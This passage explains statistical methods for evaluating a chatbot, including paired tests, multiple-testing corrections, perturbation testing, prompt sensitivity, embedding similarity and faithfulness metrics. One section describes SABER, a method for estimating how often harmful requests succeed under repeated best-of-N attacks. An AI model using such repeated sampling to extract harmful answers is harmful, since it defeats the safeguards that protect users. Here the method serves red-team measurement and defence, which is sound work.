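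Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models as an option. Such a model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required extra assumptions. It can also help testers decide whether to add new questions or repeat existing ones. The language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On one set, results varied more between questions, so new questions would help most. On the other, they varied more between repeated answers to the same question, so more repeats would help most. A bank with 240 answers from a single chatbot has far less data to fit such a model, and may do better with a simple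 interval and accurately reported counts.

### Measuring a difference with pairs

The overlap that makes altered copies poor evidence about the overall failure rate makes them good evidence about the effect of the alteration. Suppose the bank sends 100 questions in their original form and again with typing errors, and gets these results:

| | Misspelt version correct | Misspelt version wrong |
|---|---|---|
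| Original correct | 80 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 8 |

The failure rate is 10 per cent for the originals and 18 per cent for the copies. McNemar's test uses only the 12 questions whose result changed. If typing errors made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as the observed 10 to 2 would then happen about 4 per cent of the time, so the bank has some reason to think the typing errors caused the extra failures.

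If the same failure rates had come from two separate sets of 100 questions, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −1.6 to 17.6 points, compared with 1.4 to 14.6 points for the pairs. Pairing helps because each question's difficulty largely cancels out in the subtraction. When the results for both versions have equal variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.6, 100 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as two separate sets of 250 questions.

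The paired interval above uses the bell-curve formula, which Bowyer and colleagues found too narrow for small paired tests. McNemar's coin-toss calculation doesn't have that problem. Neither method can show that a typing error caused the failure on any particular question, since the chatbot might have changed its answer anyway. To show that, the bank would have to ask both versions several times.

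Pairs also help when a bank compares two chatbots, or the same chatbot before and after an update. Small differences still need many questions. Miller gives a formula for the number required to detect a true difference *δ* with 80 per cent probability, using a test at the 5 per cent level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V*/*δ*²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a difference of three percentage points, Miller arrives at 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example contains a slip. Its stated conditions give *V* = 1/12 where Miller uses 1/9, and the correct answer is about 730. But it also leaves out the randomness of individual answers. If each system gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same conditions call for about 3,600 questions. With only 100 pairs like those in the table, the bank could reliably detect a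 difference of about nine points and would often miss a smaller one.

### Forty tests at once

A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is wrong. If the bank runs 40 independent tests and the chatbot is fine in all of them, the average number of false alarms is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

The average number of false alarms doesn't depend on the tests being independent. In the earlier example, where the software printed 180 scores from the same 300 answers, testing each score at the 5 per cent level would produce nine false alarms on average if the chatbot met every standard. They might come in clusters, because a few unlucky answers can affect many scores.

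The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 tests and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, each test uses a significance level of 0.125 per cent. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction makes real faults harder to find. Suppose the bank considers a failure rate of 5 per cent acceptable and has 40 answers in each of 40 slices. Without the correction, it can flag any slice with five or more failures, but with it the threshold rises to eight. If the chatbot's true failure rate in one slice is 20 per cent, the bank will catch the fault 92 per cent of the time without the correction and only 56 per cent of the time with it.

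The bank can do better by querying the chatbot again. It can flag slices by the lenient rule, then ask 40 new questions in each flagged slice and apply the rule again. If nothing is wrong, this takes fewer than 80 extra queries on average, beyond the original 1,600. The chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 9 per cent, and the procedure catches the slice with the 20 per cent failure rate 85 per cent of the time. The second round needs new answers because rescoring the stored ones would reproduce the same chance results.

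A bank that examines all 40 slices and reports only the worst result has in effect run 40 tests, so readers need to know how many slices it examined.

### From a few tries to heavy use

Customers may put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times, and someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying until one appears. For rare but serious failures, a buyer may want to know how many prompts would fail at least once under such use. Calculating this from each prompt's measured failure rate can underestimate the number. A prompt that never failed in 100 tries has a measured rate of zero, so the calculation predicts that it will never fail, although its true rate might be one in 500.

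Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for this problem. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed failure rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. The mean rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Software finds the values of *α* and *β* that best fit the number of failures for each prompt. The expected share of prompts that fail at least once in *N* tries is then

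1 − Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large *N* this is close to 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] *N*^(−*α*), so a small *α* means that the remaining prompts hold out for a long time.

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 9.5, the mean failure rate is 5 per cent. The table compares this case with one in which every prompt fails exactly 5 per cent of the time.

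| Tries per prompt | Prompts that fail at least once, Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Prompts that fail at least once, all rates 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 31% | 40% |
| 100 | 71% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | nearly 100% |

For 100 tries, the shortcut formula gives 69.6 per cent. The columns differ because failure rates vary between prompts under the Beta model. About 11 per cent of prompts have a failure rate below one in 1,000 and will usually produce no failures in 100 tries, while others fail often and raise the average. A test that tries each prompt only once can't show whether failure rates vary or all prompts share the same rate.

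The share of prompts that fail also differs from the chance of at least one failure. If 100 users each send a different, randomly chosen prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 99.4 per cent and the expected number of failures is five in both situations. The Beta model matters when the same prompt is sent repeatedly.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three automated attackers, two language models and two graders, making 12 combinations. They sampled every request 10,000 times per combination to establish the true figures, then predicted the share that would fail within 1,000 tries from just 100. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.)

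"Just 100" means 100 tries for each request, or 15,900 queries per combination. Smaller budgets also gave useful results. With ten tries per request, the predicted share of requests that would fail within 50 tries was accurate to 0.25 points in one combination and off by 1.83 points in another. In a comparison of budgets, the average error was about 3 points for 80 requests with ten tries each. The paper lists this budget as roughly 8,000 queries, but 80 times ten is 800.

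The predictions depend on the lowest failure rates, which are also the hardest to measure. If a fifth of the prompts can never fail, the true share that fail at least once levels off at 80 per cent, while the basic Beta model predicts that it will rise towards 100. Feng and colleagues offer an extended formula with a separate group for prompts that never fail. The size of that group is hard to estimate because 100 tries can hardly distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in 10,000.

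The Beta distribution passed a statistical check of its fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error, 6 points, occurred in one of the other three. The prediction was lower than the true figure in nine of the 12 combinations, so a buyer who relies on SABER is more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. The tests covered one set of requests and two fairly small models, and extended the measurements by a factor of ten, so they don't support a forecast from ten tries to a million.

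SABER also requires tries to be independent and each prompt's failure rate to stay the same. An update to the chatbot breaks the second condition, as does blocking users after several suspicious requests. The fitted values describe only the prompts tested, so values from harmful requests can't predict errors about mortgages. Grading errors also accumulate. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 200, about 99 per cent of prompts will appear to fail at least once in 1,000 tries, even if the chatbot never fails.

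## Experiments on perturbing inputs

When a perturber alters a question, the tester has to know how the answer should change, if at all. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to go overdrawn. If she misspells "overdrawn", the answer should stay the same. If she owes 400 euros instead of 200 at the same rate, the interest should double. If the same question comes from Mehmet instead of Stefan, both should get equally good answers.

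| Alteration | What should happen | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, paraphrase, layout | The answer keeps its meaning | The meaning changes |
| Negation, altered facts | The answer changes in a known way | No change, or the wrong change |
| Swapped names | Groups get equally good answers | A difference between groups, averaged over many questions |

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and it dates from the 1990s. It helps when nobody knows the correct output. A tester who can't work out the sine of an angle can still check that a program returns the same value for 40 degrees and 140 degrees. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to language software in CheckList. It includes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, and directional tests, where the output should move in a known direction.

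CheckList treated name swaps as a kind of invariance test. They are better treated separately from other invariance tests, because one changed answer is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Mehmet might get the worse answer to one question and the better answer to the next, so the bank has to compare averages over many questions and several names.

None of these tests requires a reference answer, so they take little work to prepare. But they only measure consistency, so a chatbot that tells every customer that overdrafts are free will pass every test that adds typing errors to the question. A chatbot that sends the same reply to everything will also pass, unless the bank includes alterations that should change the answer.

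### When the altered question deserves a different answer

An invariance test is fair only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a perturber deletes "not" from "I have not missed a payment", the customer's situation changes, and a chatbot is right to change its advice. A typing error that turns 15 euros into 51 has the same effect.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) considers an alteration harmless if the accepted answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. An LLM judge checked the four riskiest alterations: typing errors, deleting small words such as "of", merging words and splitting them. It read 2,400 altered questions from six multiple-choice tests and found that five (0.2 per cent) had lost crucial information. In some of these, the software had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word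 from a statement about quantities.

Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched the judge's in 94 per cent of cases. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. Since the judge flagged almost nothing, most of the other 6 per cent must be questions where the experts saw a loss of information and the judge didn't. If the agreement figure is accurate, around 5 or 6 per cent of the questions were spoiled, and many of the effects that Romanou and colleagues report are no larger than that.

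An alteration can also distort the scores while leaving the question clear. In a programming test, splitting words turned "number" into "numbe r". Models copied the broken name into their programs, which then failed to run even though the logic was sound.

A stricter approach is to discard doubtful alterations before testing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test of what language models would deal with first, for example when rain starts falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Two judges screened each paraphrase, and the researchers dropped it if either judge objected. They did not repair rejected paraphrases or take the tested models' answers into account, so they could not favour paraphrases that gave a convenient result. However, strict screening may leave only the mildest rewordings.

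In specialist subjects, it can take an expert to judge whether a change to the input should change the answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two versions of a request for advice on heart disease, based on guidelines from NICE, the body that issues medical guidance in England. The patient's body mass index is 30 in one version and 29 in the other. He counts as obese in both, because he is Chinese and NICE uses a threshold of 27.5 for people of Chinese background. A tester who knew only the usual threshold of 30 could easily misclassify the change as one that might justify different advice.

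### Why one answer per version is too few

Even a fair alteration can seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers a question about suspending loan payments 80 per cent of the time, however the customer spells it. If a tester collects one answer to each version, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the original gets a correct answer and the misspelt copy gets a wrong one. Over 100 such questions, typing errors will seem to cause about 16 failures. They will also seem to fix about 16, but a tester looking only for failures might not notice.

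Now suppose typing errors lower the chatbot's success rate on this question to 50 per cent. The same pattern then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. This is only 2.5 times its probability if typing errors had no effect, so one pair of answers is weak evidence of an effect.

Ten answers to each version are still too few. If the model answers the original correctly eight times and the copy five times, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35 per cent of the time. With 40 answers each, a gap of 32 to 20 would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The paired tests described earlier need fewer answers per question because they pool many questions, but they measure the average effect of typing errors, not the effect on one question.

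### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Counting correct answers also requires someone to decide which answers are correct. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposed distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), which avoids this by comparing the answers with each other. The improved version from 2025 has four steps.

1. Ask the original question *k* times and the altered question *k* times.
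2. Turn every answer into an embedding vector and compute the cosine similarity of pairs of answers. One set, *P*₀, contains the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 similarities among the answers to the original, which show how much those answers vary anyway. The other set, *P*₁, contains the *k*² similarities between an answer to the original and an answer to the altered question.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are with a number *ω*. Rauba and colleagues mainly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½*D*(*P*₀‖*M*) + ½*D*(*P*₁‖*M*). Here *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D* (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how badly one distribution approximates another. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical.
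4. Pool the 2*k* answers, deal them at random into two groups of *k*, and compute *ω* again. Repeat this *B* times and count the number of shuffles, *c*, in which *ω* is at least as large as it was for the real groups. The *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*).

The last step is a permutation test. If the alteration has no effect, all 2*k* answers come from the same distribution and are exchangeable, meaning it makes no difference which of them are labeled "original". The *ω* for the real grouping should then be typical of the values for random groupings. If it is unusually large, the alteration probably changed the answers.

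Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the alteration. If the bank sends all the original questions on Monday and all the altered ones on Tuesday, and the supplier updates the model overnight, the bank may well mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the typing errors. Mixing the two versions in random order prevents this. Each query also needs a new conversation, because the answers aren't independent if the chatbot can draw on its earlier ones.

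The similarities are not exchangeable, because each answer affects many of them. With *k* = 10, there are 145 similarities but only 20 answers. The 2024 version shuffled the similarities. In 2025, Rauba and colleagues shuffled the answers instead and explained that the correlation between similarities undermines the older procedure. The *p*-values from 2024 are therefore less trustworthy.

A small *p*-value shows that the answers changed in a way the similarity measure can detect. It doesn't show that they became worse, since typing errors might lead the chatbot to ask what the customer means. A large *p*-value is harder to interpret. Rauba and colleagues describe it as "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity measure. The alteration may have had no effect, *k* may have been too small, or the similarity measure may have missed a difference that matters, such as a fee of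 50 euros instead of 15.

### What a comparison costs

Each comparison takes 2*k* queries, and the shuffling needs no more because it reuses the answers. Rauba and colleagues estimate that embedding the answers would cost at most $13 for 50,000 perturbations.

They leave the choice of *k* to the user and don't state the value behind their own results. The number of possible shuffles sets a lower limit on *k*. Six answers can be split into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways, so with *k* = 3 an exact test cannot give a *p*-value below 5 per cent, however much the answers differ. If the bank makes 40 comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction, each *p*-value must be at most 0.125 per cent. This is impossible with *k* = 5 (252 ways) and just possible with *k* = 6 (924 ways).

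Forty comparisons of 12 queries each take 480 queries, twice the bank's budget. If all 40 test alterations of the same question, they can share the answers to the original, which reduces the total to 246. But *k* = 6 only makes a positive result possible, and a realistic test needs more answers. According to a formula that Rauba and colleagues give, each of 40 tests needs about twice as many answers per version as a single test to have the same chance of detecting an effect.

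At *k* = 20, the bank's 240 queries would cover six separate comparisons. DBPA is therefore better suited to examining a few important questions closely than to searching across many topics.

### What the method found

Rauba and colleagues tried DBPA on nine language models by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them. None of the medical roles produced a significant change for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the other four roles, two produced a significant change for GPT-4 and three did for GPT-3.5.

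They concluded that the seven smaller models did not follow this pattern. But Llama-3.1-8B had the same counts as GPT-3.5, with significant changes for none of the medical roles and three of the others. Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse, with significant changes for three medical roles and none of the others. Phi-3-mini showed no significant change for any role, which may mean that it ignored the instruction or that its answers varied too much for the test to detect a change.

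A second experiment included alterations that should affect a model's advice on heart disease, such as changing a patient's cholesterol enough to put him in another risk group, and alterations that should not, such as changing his name. This let Rauba and colleagues count correct detections and false alarms separately. Phi-3 was the best model for a user who would accept a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5 per cent.

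In the 2024 version's test of paraphrases, 5 per cent produced a significant change for GPT-3.5, 15 per cent for GPT-4 and 45 per cent for one of the small models. The significance threshold was also 5 per cent, so false alarms alone could account for the GPT-3.5 result. Rauba and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are more robust, but the trend is loose. The share was lower for GPT-2, a model from 2019, than for the far more capable Llama-3.1-8B (18 against 25 per cent), and the GPT-4 result had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over repeated runs.

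The method's weak point is its sensitivity to technical choices. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with the embedding model that Rauba and colleagues normally use, but all four did with three other embedding models. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another common measure, the energy distance, raised the number of significant roles from two of eight to all eight. A bank that tried several combinations and reported only one could get almost any result it wanted, so it should choose the measure before it sees the answers.

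When the question was 800 tokens or longer, no role had a significant effect. Chatbots that add retrieved documents to every prompt often handle texts of that length, so effects may be harder to detect there.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers disagree about how much harmless changes affect language models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. It tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had large spreads too. In two of the comparisons between models, changing the layout turned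 a lead of at least two points into a deficit of at least two points about 14 per cent of the time.

Wording also seemed to matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat was 45 points.

Spreads can mislead in small tests, because chance alone almost always produces a gap between the best and worst of ten results. Suppose the bank's chatbot fails on 10 per cent of questions regardless of layout, and the bank tests ten layouts on the same 40 questions. If results for the same question in different layouts have a correlation of 0.6, the expected spread is about 9 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues assumed 1,000 examples per task, so chance explains much less of their result.

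Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute the reported prompt sensitivity to the scoring. In many older studies, including most of the results from Sclar and colleagues, the software counted the permitted option with the highest model probability as the answer, instead of checking a written answer. Other studies searched the output for a fixed pattern. Both methods can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "Option 2" when the software is looking for "B", and some prompts encourage such forms more than others.

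To test this explanation, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with an LLM judge. On a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 under the judge, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

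Two further results support their explanation. On a mathematics test, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, the ordinary scoring was as stable as the judge's. The judge also reduced the variation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14 points to 1.8. That model belongs to the same family as several that Sclar and colleagues tested, so improvements in newer models can't be the only reason for the difference.

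Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Human annotators graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52 per cent. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes, though inconsistent grading may explain some. The failures and improvements largely cancel in an average, so a bank's overall accuracy can hold steady even though some customers get a wrong answer because of how they worded the question.

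### What newer experiments add

Hua and colleagues varied templates but didn't test typing errors. In 2026, Romanou and colleagues tested typing errors and rewording on models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two 2025 models that have since had successors. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
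|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces in the text | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Paraphrase, worst of three kinds | 0.4 | 5.7 | None (accuracy rose) |

The results for paraphrases mostly support Hua and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing, and none of the six open models lost more than 1.2 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked four models 262 questions in two wordings, with four answers to each, and also found no statistically reliable change, though it warns that other rewordings might have an effect.

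GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, is the exception. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.7 points under all three kinds of paraphrase and several other mild changes, even extra spaces around punctuation. But adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt changed its accuracy by less than a point. Romanou and colleagues don't explain why paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy so much more than the other models'.

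The large effect of quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B looks like a scoring problem. The software accepted an answer only if it appeared inside a special tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks reduced accuracy to 10.7 per cent, far below the 20 to 25 per cent or so that random guessing would get on most of these tests. A model that was merely confused should do about as well as guessing, so the low score suggests that the software often found no answer to grade.

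Typing errors seem to lower accuracy, but probably by less than the table suggests. By default, the software tried to put an error in about half of all words, far more than most customers make. Some questions may also have lost their meaning. If 6 per cent of them became unanswerable and Claude Opus 4.5 guessed on those, that would explain about three points of its 4.3-point fall in accuracy.

As in the study by Hua and colleagues, individual results varied more than the averages. Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in right and wrong answers into differences between questions and between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues collected only one answer per version, so these shares include ordinary sampling variation and are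 upper limits on the effect of changing the version.

Romanou and colleagues also combined alterations in pairs, using one small model and one test. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to 45 per cent, far more than either alteration alone, and the result depended on which came first. A suite that chains perturbers should therefore record their order. The amount of each alteration also matters, since two larger models generally lost more accuracy as typing errors increased. The bank could count the errors in a sample of real customer messages and set its perturber to the same rate. Otherwise it may reject a good chatbot for failing on unrealistic messages.

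## Experiments on how accurately embedders and metrics measure

After a perturber produces realistic messages, embedders sort the questions and metrics grade the answers, and both make mistakes. An embedder may put a mortgage question under accounts, and a metric may pass an answer that gives the wrong fee. These mistakes aren't visible in the reported failure rate, so a bank has to measure them separately.

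### Mislabelled questions

Suppose 40 of the bank's 240 questions are about mortgages, and the chatbot fails on 30 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The embedder puts 80 per cent of the mortgage questions in the mortgage slice, along with 10 per cent of the others. The slice then contains 32 mortgage questions and 20 others, and its expected failure rate is 20 per cent. The remaining questions, which include eight about mortgages, have an expected failure rate of 6 per cent, so the measured gap is 14 points when the true gap is 25.

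The purity of a slice is the share of its questions that belong there, here 62 per cent and 96 per cent. If labelling mistakes have nothing to do with whether the chatbot fails, then

measured gap = true gap × (purity of one slice + purity of the other − 1).

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses both purity and the performance gap to judge how well software has divided a dataset into groups. It penalizes very small groups because they can look pure by chance.

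Labelling mistakes are often systematic, though. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a language model may label some topics, writing styles or groups of people less accurately than others, and that this can distort results even when overall accuracy is high. If the embedder often misses mortgage questions with typing errors, and the chatbot fails on the same questions, the embedder will assign the worst failures to the wrong slice.

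Measured accuracy depends heavily on the category. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared automatic labels for online news comments with human ones. One labeller, Haiku-100, flagged 7.5 per cent of comments as toxic, the same share as the human labels, but it found only 37 per cent of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Only about 36 per cent of the comments in its "toxic" slice would therefore be toxic, and any measured gap between the slices would be less than a third of the true one. Other settings found from 18 to 73 per cent of the toxic comments, and some of the tools had learned from labels in the same dataset.

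Some of these disagreements come from unclear categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models and three human coders repeat yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The models' labels matched the humans' more often on tasks where the humans agreed with each other. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), agreement on the emotions in a text was 70 to 80 per cent, both between two people and between people and a model. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that people's best agreement on categories of evaluative language was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

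A bank can therefore trust slices based on language or question length more than slices based on whether a customer sounds annoyed. For the vaguer categories, it should first have two people label a sample, because no embedder can be accurate if those people can't agree on the labels.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes neither similarity because the direction stays the same. Vectors for real texts have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

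Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised an early theoretical objection to cosine similarity in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied simple recommendation models that give every user and film a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. For example, if a user has the vector (1, 1) and two films have (2, 1) and (2, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine similarity is 0.6. Halving the first number in every film's vector and doubling it in every user's leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers the films' similarity to 0. Doing the opposite to the original vectors also leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.88.

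One common way of training such models doesn't fix this scaling, so the similarities depend on an arbitrary choice. Another fixes it, but not necessarily at a value that matches people's sense of similarity. The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks. They suggest training a model on cosine similarity itself, which removes the freedom to rescale. Their result is a good reason to test a text-embedding model before relying on it, but it doesn't show that any particular model fails.

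Experiments on text have found other failures. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity understated the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgments. Negation is a bigger problem for grading answers. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test with a negated sentence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer was nearly as similar to its own negation as to the answer under test.

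Embedders also have trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20 per cent and 5 per cent. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy varied widely with the model and the number format. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74 per cent with numbers such as 0.8 but 49 per cent with four-digit whole numbers. This task is harder than the bank's, because the model has to recognise that 20 is more than 15, whereas the bank's reference answer would state the correct fee.

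*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a use closer to the bank's. It audited a "drift guard", software that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning and raises an alarm if its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The guard missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Rewrites that changed a quantity usually scored higher than faithful ones.

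According to Frias, cosine similarity mostly tracks wording. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a full paraphrase replaces nearly all of its words. In his texts, natural reversals shared about 72 per cent of their vocabulary with the original, and full paraphrases about 6 per cent. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best of nine embedding configurations gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90 per cent of the time. So the vectors contain some information about meaning, but differences in wording can obscure it. His main test set had only 80 pairs of texts and one annotator, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

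Length probably adds to the problem. One wrong fee in a long answer about overdrafts is a small part of the text, so it should move the vector very little. A short reference answer such as "15 euros" may also score poorly against a polite paragraph that gives the same fee.

### Why 0.4 or 0.8 means nothing by itself

The scale of similarity scores varies between embedding models, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Some models crowd their vectors into a narrow range of directions, which makes even unrelated texts look similar. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether a model's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

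Frias gave the drift guard 71 rewrites, some that kept the meaning and some that changed it, and all of them scored above 0.83. Either threshold used in the Unique trial, 0.4 or 0.8, would have passed them all. He also tried the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit. The grader has a default threshold of 0.8, and with nine embedding configurations it accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers.

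To make a threshold meaningful, people have to mark a sample of the chatbot's answers as right or wrong. The bank can then calculate what share of each kind passes. Suppose 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones score above 0.8. A chatbot that is always right would then have a pass rate of 90 per cent, and one that is always wrong would have a pass rate of 60 per cent. Without those two figures, a buyer can't tell whether a pass rate of 75 per cent is good.

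The calibration may not carry over to other questions. Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared much of their wording and pairs that shared little, depending on the model and task. He then tried a rule that took shared wording into account, and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of text. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The rule scored 75 per cent on one set and 53 per cent on another from a separate writing session.

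### Checking an answer against its sources

Faithfulness metrics score an answer by the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support, which avoids the problem of comparing whole texts. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model labels the claims and a simple program counts the labels.

Suppose the chatbot writes that an overdraft costs 15 euros, that customers can apply in the app and that approval takes a day. The retrieved passages confirm the fee, say that customers must apply at a branch and don't mention approval times. The passages support one of the three claims, so faithfulness is 0.33. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) counts contradicted claims separately, and their share here is also 0.33.

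Some tools define faithfulness differently. According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the DeepEval library measures the absence of contradictions, so the example would score 0.67. DeepEval's score was about 0.90 for systems that retrieved passages but 0.978 for a system that received none, because almost any answer looks faithful when there are no passages to contradict. A buyer comparing two vendors' faithfulness scores should first check that both used the same definition.

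Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, concluded that language-model evaluators commonly correlate best with human judgement of faithfulness. In *ragR* (2026), automatic and human verdicts agreed for 90 to 93 per cent of items. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and more than 0.77 with those of a GPT-5.1 judge.

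However, an automatic judge can easily match people's average score when nearly every answer is good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people gave 100 answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness, and the automatic judge gave 4.82. But the correlation between individual scores was only 0.59, so the judge was much less reliable at picking out the weaker answers than at matching the average.

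*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, which a judge can't raise by approving everything. GPT-4o averaged 73 per cent when it checked claim by claim with the prompt from RAGAS, a widely used library, and 77 per cent when it judged whole summaries with another prompt. Splitting an answer into claims shows where a fault lies, but it didn't make the judgements more accurate in these tests.

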